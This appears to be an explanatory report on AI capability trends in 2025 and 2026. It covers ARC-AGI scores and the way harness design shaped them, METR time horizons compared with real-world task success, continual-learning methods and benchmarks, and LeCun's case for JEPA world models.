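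In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine more rules. By May, the best score was about 3%. The figures below come from eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* for the launch, and from ARC Prize's review of 2025 and its *Results* for 2026.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 | 0.0% | $0.12 |
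| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 at about 14 times the cost. Its system is a refinement loop that proposes a solution, checks it, corrects it and repeats. ARC puzzles suit this method because the system can check a candidate rule against the example pairs, and a rule that fails to reproduce even one pair must be wrong.

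### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that human designers made every game by hand and that players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. A model receives each frame of the game as text, with the level number, and chooses an action. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. In the six games of an earlier preview, each new level introduced new mechanics, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

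One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, played it in a set-up that let the model write and run code. It started with a program for finding routes, then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols move. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

The preview allowed up to 96,000 steps in each private game and used the number of actions only to break ties, so a program could succeed by trying nearly everything. The full version gives a model a lower score if it needs more actions than a human baseline. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

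ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person scores lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The best score at launch was 0.5% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% at a cost of more than $10,000 (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). Scores then rose quickly. The standard-harness scores from November are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

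| Date | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | With the provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model and does not name the harness. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 must come from the right-hand column's conditions, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard ones.

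### Why the harness matters so much

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In a game, it sends the model each new state, carries out the action the model chooses and controls how much of the game's history the model sees on its next turn. The model's parameters don't change during play, so its only information about the rules of a new game comes from what the harness sends it.

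OpenAI examined the official harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its list of moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

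According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every provider's official scores to keep comparisons fair. The parties disputed whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Anthropic's interface had. If it had, the interface explains part of the July gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

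ARC Prize now reports two results, one from its standard harness and one from a "provider adapter". The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI does in its own products. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and the total cost of each run at several levels of reasoning effort.

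| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as proof that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. The no-reasoning setting should leave little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gain probably came from preserving the rest of the conversation.

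TNW also criticises the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) adopts a rule for its own tests that would have prevented this confusion. It treats any change to a game's description, or to what the agent can do in it, as a different environment, and requires comparisons to keep the environment fixed.

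The adapter contains nothing about the games, and human testers also remembered their earlier thoughts. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to rely on its own notes, and the standard harness tests whether a model can. Astra already took good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

### What closed each gap

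The evidence suggests that o3's gains on ARC-AGI-1 came from reasoning training and inference compute. Entrants with the largest language models had done no better than teams with small budgets, and the released version of o3 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Extra compute per puzzle raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, but most of the improvement over GPT-4o's 5% came without it. Practice also helped, since OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles.

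According to Knoop, reasoning models beat ARC-AGI-1, and the coding agents of November and December 2025 beat ARC-AGI-2. Refinement loops fit his account, since a coding agent also writes a candidate solution, tests it and repairs it.

Larger base models seem to have helped too. On ARC-AGI-2, the four Claude models post-trained in the same batch scored, from smallest to largest, 61.3% (Haiku 5.5), 83.9% (Sonnet 5.5), 93.3% (Opus 5.5) and 93.8% (Fable 5.2). On ARC-AGI-3, Haiku scored 2.8% and Sonnet 72.4%, though ARC Prize does not say which harness it used for either.

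A high score does not require a large model, however. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winning group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The previous year's winning score was 24.03%. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Without pretraining on a large body of text, it presumably learned mostly from puzzles, which is close to what Chollet meant by buying skill.

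Software made the largest measurable difference on ARC-AGI-3, because researchers could change it while keeping the model the same. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, higher than Astra's score on the standard harness, though the conditions differed. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' earlier entry, which won a prize in the summer, was a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. Better models also helped. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private games with similar help.

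Practice on similar games is the hardest cause to rule out. Nobody can memorise the hidden games, as ARC Prize points out, but a developer can build thousands like them and use them for RL, and OpenAI has not said whether it did. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, had already linked the reasoning ability of current models to how well their training covers a subject, and warned of new forms of benchmark contamination.

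### Whether high scores show general ability

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It calls the result a milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

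The action count also covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it measures experience during the game but not the trillions of tokens and the RL that came before it. This is fair if the games are far from anything in training, but less so if Astra practised on similar ones. Astra also cost more than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming the semi-private set still had the 55 games on which ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

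Success on one version has been a poor guide to success on the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Yet each new version has lasted less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months until a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months, if the adapter counts. Models may be becoming more general, or developers may have become quicker at training for each ARC Prize release. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, will test whether a system can create new ideas, whereas the existing versions test whether it can discover rules that somebody else wrote.

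### Time horizons and real work

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and s sets how steeply p falls as t increases. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon was about 4 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, s would be 1, and the model would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

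METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks so long that the model fails them. Forecasters therefore extrapolate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which five extra points have roughly corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. An error of five points would roughly double or halve such an estimate.

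The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that these figures badly overstate what AI does in practice. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

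Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take METR's programmers as long as 160 minutes. That would reduce the gap to a factor of about three or four, which two more doublings of the horizon would close. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close even large gaps. His stronger claim is that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast, which would mean the gap is widening.

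He blames the kind of task that benchmarks contain. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, but real work is often less clear-cut. Tasks that can be marked automatically also suit RL, so models should be expected to do best on what benchmarks measure.

The groups Naam criticises had anticipated some of this. METR knew that experts work faster than its baseline and has been working on more realistic tests. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario he criticises, had warned that real-world horizons might be much shorter than benchmark ones. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR also judged that AI-assisted research probably explains most of the recent speed-up in the company's capability index. That would be surprising if AI were useful only for 16-minute jobs.

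Another possible explanation for the slow growth at OpenAI is that researchers hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate at each task length even as ability rose. OpenAI could check this by giving every new model the same set of past internal tasks.

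## Continual learning: models that keep learning after release

People usually get better at a job over months as they learn where things are kept, what their colleagues expect and which of their own habits cause trouble. A language model does not improve in this way, because its developer fixes its parameters, or weights, before release. Continual learning means learning from new experience and retaining it without losing old skills, and many researchers think AGI requires it.

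Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude seems to remember its users because it looks up earlier chats in a separate database, while its weights stay the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. That part of the test measures whether a model can remember stories and events, recall things exactly, and form associations, such as applying a user's correction unprompted in later sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of this ability "amnesia", and describe databases and very long inputs as workarounds that hide it.

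The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that learning from an experience takes more than storing it. Its example is a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A written list would solve that problem, but to learn from the experience, the robot would also have to work out from the list that some plants need less water, and treat new plants accordingly.

### How much data people and models need

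Ilya Sutskever said in 2024 that the gains from pretraining were levelling off. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made the broader criticism that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", although they train on far more data. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models resemble the first.

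Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 160 million words in 15 years. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, roughly 70,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, and Llama 3 covers far more subjects than any teenager. But the gap is also large in narrower training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions during reinforcement learning, while a student who solved 20 problems a day for five years would solve 36,500.

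Evolution could explain part of the gap. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent eyesight. He doubts that evolution prepared people for mathematics and programming, which are recent, and concludes that people probably have a better learning method. This doesn't quite follow, because people may use much older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, in mathematics. He also says neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the human method harder to copy.

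Sutskever thinks people judge their own progress as they go. A learner driver, for example, knows at once when a turn has gone badly. He expects a "value function", which estimates partway through a task whether things are going well, to make RL more efficient, but he doesn't think it would fix models' poor generalisation. He said he had ideas about what would, but couldn't discuss them publicly. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is built on the belief that such ideas exist, so he has a stake in the argument as well as expertise.

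GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against the strongest version of his claim. They show that a model can learn quickly from little experience within a single session, at least after a great deal of earlier training. But if Astra played the same game the next day without its record of the first session, it would have to start again.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could keep training a model after release, but new training tends to damage what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

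Suppose a very small model predicts how many days a parcel will take:

days = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

The input a is 1 for every parcel, and b is 1 for foreign parcels and 0 for domestic ones. The weights are w₁ and w₂. Domestic parcels take one day and foreign parcels take three. The developer first trains the model on domestic parcels, which gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Next, the developer trains it only on foreign parcels. The model at first predicts one day for these, which is too low. Both weights contribute to the prediction, so training raises both equally until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model now correctly predicts three days for foreign parcels, but it predicts two days for domestic ones.

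The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have been right for both kinds of parcel, and training on a mixture of the two kinds would have found them. The model had room for both facts, but nothing in the new examples preserved the old one. Developers therefore often mix old data with new. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, instead attributes forgetting to a network's limited capacity, which forces it to discard some old information to make room for new. Mixing in old data would not solve that problem, though a larger network might.

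Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has founded a company to build agents that keep learning, but nobody has yet published evidence that his cure works in a large language model.

To measure forgetting, researchers train a model on several tasks in turn, then compare its final score on each earlier task with its score just after learning that task. If a model scores 60% on the first task and 70% on the second just after learning each, but 50% and 40% after learning a third, its average change is (−10 − 30) ÷ 2 = −20 percentage points.

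*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The tasks were using software tools, answering questions about financial data and answering biology questions, each with 500 training examples. One method, GEPA, left the weights alone and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions. It raised performance on the finance task by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Rewriting instructions can therefore cause forgetting, as changing weights can, if the program that edits the instructions is rewarded only for the current task.

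The most stable method trained the weights on each new task while keeping the model's outputs close to those of its previous version. It was the only one of the eight methods to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

### The cost and risk of changing a released model

Besides forgetting, continual learning faces obstacles in storing and serving models. If each user's copy of a model learned separately, the developer would have to store every copy. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million personal copies would take 140 petabytes. The developer could also no longer serve many users from one copy in a chip's memory.

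Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this cost by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them:

W′ = W + B × A

W is a table of the model's weights, and A and B are much smaller tables. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 8,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 8,000, so together they hold 512,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. According to Transformer, an adapter for a whole model takes about as much storage as a short phone video. But a small adapter works better for small changes than for large new skills.

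Testing may be a bigger obstacle to updating a deployed model than computing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of an update is "loss of certification". Benchmark reports, security reviews and customers' integration tests all refer to one fixed set of weights, so after an update none of them strictly describes the model in use. A million personal copies, each updated daily, would produce 365 million versions a year. At Davos in 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi also said that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

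Users could also teach a model bad behaviour, deliberately or by accident. A misleading note can change what a model does too, but a person can read and delete a note more easily than they can find one bad lesson among billions of weights.

### Notes, retrieval and long inputs

These costs help explain why companies mostly keep the weights fixed and change the model's input instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the input. A memory system does the same with notes from earlier sessions. The simplest method is to keep the whole record in the context window, the text a model can process at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels.

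Hendrycks and colleagues consider long inputs inefficient and expensive, and doubt that such inputs can handle work that takes days or weeks to learn. If the record of one programming task takes 100,000 tokens, a context window of 2 million tokens holds the records of 20 tasks. An agent that does ten tasks a day would fill it in two days. After that, software has to delete or summarise some of the records.

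*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models learn from such records. It contains sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. A system that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes, so the system also has to discard outdated knowledge.

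A strong model could score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its past experience and once starting afresh on every question. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%. The table gives the average gain across the six fields, with 95% confidence intervals.

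| Model | What the system keeps | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The full record | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The record, compacted by Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model writes | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | The full record | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
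| GPT-5.4 | A playbook of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model writes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full record clearly beat notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it, and the intervals for Sonnet's three systems overlap or nearly overlap. Some systems also persisted in early mistakes after the task's feedback had exposed them, so a perfect memory would not be enough.

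The benchmark's sequences have only tens of tasks, too few to show what happens when months of work no longer fit in the context window. The models tested all date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping more of the history helped a great deal. Later models may use the same records better.

### Learning through the weights

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared records and weight updates directly. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks in each environment had something in common that the model could learn. For example, all the programming tasks involved the same code repository. The score counted only the 16 attempts the model made at each new task before learning from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

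The team updated the weights through a rank-32 LoRA adapter, using GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. The best method without weight updates kept one successful attempt from each earlier task in the model's input. The table shows success rates, averaged over five orderings of the tasks.

| Method | Code repair | App tasks | Simulated laboratory | Database repair | Average |
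|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past successes in the input | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Keeping records of past successes in the input raised the average by 20.6 points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Combining the two added 2.2 points over the records alone, which is not much more than the standard error of about 1 point on each average. A record gives the model the exact commands that worked last time, whereas a weight update shifts it slightly towards attempts that worked.

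The record method with the best average also stopped adding attempts once its token allowance was full. After that, the model still benefited from its early experience but learned nothing more from its records, unlike an employee who is still improving in the second year.

The two methods also changed the model's behaviour differently. With records, it worked faster but less carefully. It looked up the apps' documentation less and less, until it hardly did so at all. On the database tasks, it also increasingly submitted answers without running a test query, and it submitted more wrong answers. Adding GRPO, which rewarded correct answers, partly corrected this. The model went back to running test queries but still skipped the lookups it no longer needed.

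Self-distillation, another way of updating the weights, trained the model to match the predictions it made after reading a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. Used alone, it lowered the average to 27.1%, mostly because the model did worse on the app tasks. Whether updating the weights helps therefore depends on the training method.

Facts that change over time are a harder test, because the model has to update some facts without losing others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, to teach models changed facts, and also tested them on unchanged ones. It scored answers on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. Rewriting the model's instructions gave the best scores on changed facts, 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The method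 that had been most stable across the three unrelated tasks did badly here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes with less damage. Even the best score on changed facts was low, so none of the eight methods kept this small model reliably up to date.

A model may also learn a fact better if it sees the fact in many forms. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts one after another. With every training method, the models were better at using a new fact in questions they had not seen if they trained on varied examples instead of the same text repeated.

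*Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, presents SEAL, a method in which the model produces this variety itself. Given a new document, the model writes its own training material, such as a list of the document's implications, and then trains on it. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that improves its later answers. People no longer have to prepare every example, but each update can still overwrite older knowledge. Asawa and colleagues point out that researchers usually test such methods on inserting facts or on new tasks with ready-made training sets. These tests don't show whether a system improves through its own work.

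### Memory built into the network

Google's Titans architecture, published in December 2024, is an attempt to make learning during use part of how the network operates. It adds a small memory module to a larger model. As the model reads, the module updates its own weights whenever something surprising appears, while the main model's weights stay fixed. If a report gives a company's address as Leeds and a later page says Oslo, the second address is surprising and should cause a larger update than a sentence that repeats the first. The module can hold information from far back in a document without keeping every token in the window.

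*Nested Learning* extends the idea to many speeds of learning. Some parts of the network change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly, which protects older knowledge. The design resembles a common account of the brain, in which the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. Google built a model called Hope this way and reported that it beat standard transformers on several tests of continual learning and long inputs.

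Hope has only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and nobody has shown publicly that the design works at the size of a leading model. Google mostly measured how much Hope forgets, and did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic work. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the network should change and when. *Nested Learning*'s lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his method was enough to solve the problem.

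### Whether the workarounds are enough

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continual learning distracts researchers. If developers keep scaling current systems, he expects "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world without continual learning, which could be true even if AGI requires it. In August 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The results published in 2026 fall well short of that, though companies may have better undisclosed methods.

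Frequent retraining could do much of what long inputs can't. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, so a customer who always uses the newest model may wait only a couple of months for new knowledge. Developers can also continue training an existing model on new data with some old data mixed in, which costs much less than training a new one from scratch. But retraining mainly teaches a model what is useful to many customers. A law firm, for example, would not want its confidential cases used to train a model that its rivals also use.

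The disagreement is therefore largely about skills that are specific to one workplace and take more experience to learn than a model's input can hold. Good notes can capture an expert's advantage if it consists mostly of facts and procedures, but they will miss much of it if it comes from judgement that people develop through hundreds of cases and cannot write down.

Researchers could test whether notes and a long input can replace weight updates by giving the same six months of real work, in the same order, to a model without memory, a model with notes and a long input, a model with weight updates, and a newly hired person. Notes and a long input would be enough for that job if the model using them kept improving as fast as the person, even after its records outgrew the context window. They would not be enough if that model levelled off while the person and the model with weight updates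 kept improving. The researchers would also have to retest old skills and safety along the way, since a system that improves at one job by losing other abilities has not solved the problem.

Existing experiments are much shorter and compare AI systems only with one another. Of the four environments in the main comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, database repair had the longest sequence, with 44 tasks, and GRPO alone did about as well there as the best record method. In the other three, with 21 or 22 tasks each, record methods did far better than GRPO alone. Weight updates may catch up as experience accumulates, but database repair also differs from the other environments in ways besides length, so sequence length may not explain the result.

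*Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast AGI with confidence, because models had none of this ability and there was no upward trend to extrapolate. Testing each new generation of models on benchmarks such as Asawa and colleagues' would begin to establish a trend. The results would show how quickly models are getting better at using their records, but not whether records can replace lasting changes to the weights.

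## World models and learning without human text

Several well-known researchers have left large laboratories because they think general intelligence needs something other than a bigger language model. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models, which predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. David Silver left Google DeepMind soon afterwards to build systems that learn by trial and error. Ilya Sutskever's company is looking for a way to make models generalise from less data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes their shared conviction that evolution gave people a basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text can't recreate. It also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

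### LeCun's case against next-token prediction

In September 2026, LeCun told an audience in Paris that language models were "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Part of his argument, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

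A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, that is about 10^14 bytes, similar to the 6 × 10^13 bytes in Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens at 4 bytes each. But most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind also learn how objects and people behave. The argument for learning from sensory data is stronger when it rests on the kind of information rather than the amount, since few people write down things like how far a cup can tip before it falls.

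LeCun also argues that predicting the next token is not planning. A planning system predicts the result of each possible action and picks the action whose result is closest to its goal, whereas a language model picks a token because it is likely to come next. Reasoning models weaken this objection, since they can write out several options, trace the consequences of each and drop the bad ones before answering. But they mostly do this in words or code, which suits algebra better than judging whether a stack of plates will topple.

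His most testable claim is that errors compound with length. He has often expressed it in talks as

P = (1 − e)^n

P is the probability that an answer is correct, n is its length in tokens, and e is the chance that any one token makes the answer irrecoverably wrong. With e = 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

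DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote solutions thousands of tokens long and got 77.9% of the AIME problems right. For a 5,000-token solution, that implies an e of at most 1 in 20,000. METR's measurements test the shape of the curve as well. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours. If its chance of a fatal error had been the same in every hour of work, its success rate would have fallen to 50% at

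4 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 12.4 hours

METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Success therefore falls with task length, as LeCun predicts, and somewhat more slowly than his formula implies, though both horizons are uncertain. The formula is much less useful as evidence of a limit, because e has not stayed fixed. The error rate per hour of work halves each time the horizon doubles, and by Redwood Research's figures the horizon has doubled about every three months.

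The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose that at each step, a correct chain of reasoning has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model has a 10% chance of noticing and repairing a wrong one. As the chain gets longer, its probability of being right settles at 10 ÷ (10 + 1) = 91%. Without repairs, that probability would fall to 0.7% after 500 steps. R1-Zero learned to check its earlier steps, and an agent that runs its code gets an error message when the code fails. Mistakes that produce no warning are harder to repair, and the formula may still describe those fairly well.

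### Predicting representations instead of tokens

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a video of a ball rolling past a tree, a model that generates the next frame has to guess the position of every leaf. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can include the ball's path and leave out the leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-documented example. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, describe the training:

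1. The training program cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, or representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers for the hidden blocks.

The loss is the total difference between the predictions and those answers:

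loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, and Δ marks where the missing blocks were. E is the encoder, P the predictor and E′ the copy. If the prediction for a block is (0.3, 0.7) and the answer is (0.2, 0.9), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

If the encoder and its copy gave (0, 0) for every video, the predictor could do the same, and the loss would be zero although the networks had learned nothing. Researchers call this failure collapse. Language models avoid it because the text determines the correct token, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

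V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse by never adjusting the copy to reduce the loss. After each step, the training program moves the copy's weights slightly towards the encoder's:

new E′ = m × old E′ + (1 − m) × E

If m were 0.999, half of a change in the encoder would take about 700 steps to reach the copy. The encoder's target therefore changes slowly, which keeps the two networks from quickly converging on a trivial answer. A constant output would still score perfectly, so the method makes collapse unlikely but not impossible. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) uses a more direct safeguard, requiring the representations to spread out like a bell curve in every direction, which a constant output would not do.

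### What V-JEPA 2's robots did

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. Scale helped here too. Assran and colleagues raised the average score on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%, by using more videos, a larger model (a billion parameters instead of 300 million), longer training, and longer clips at higher resolution.

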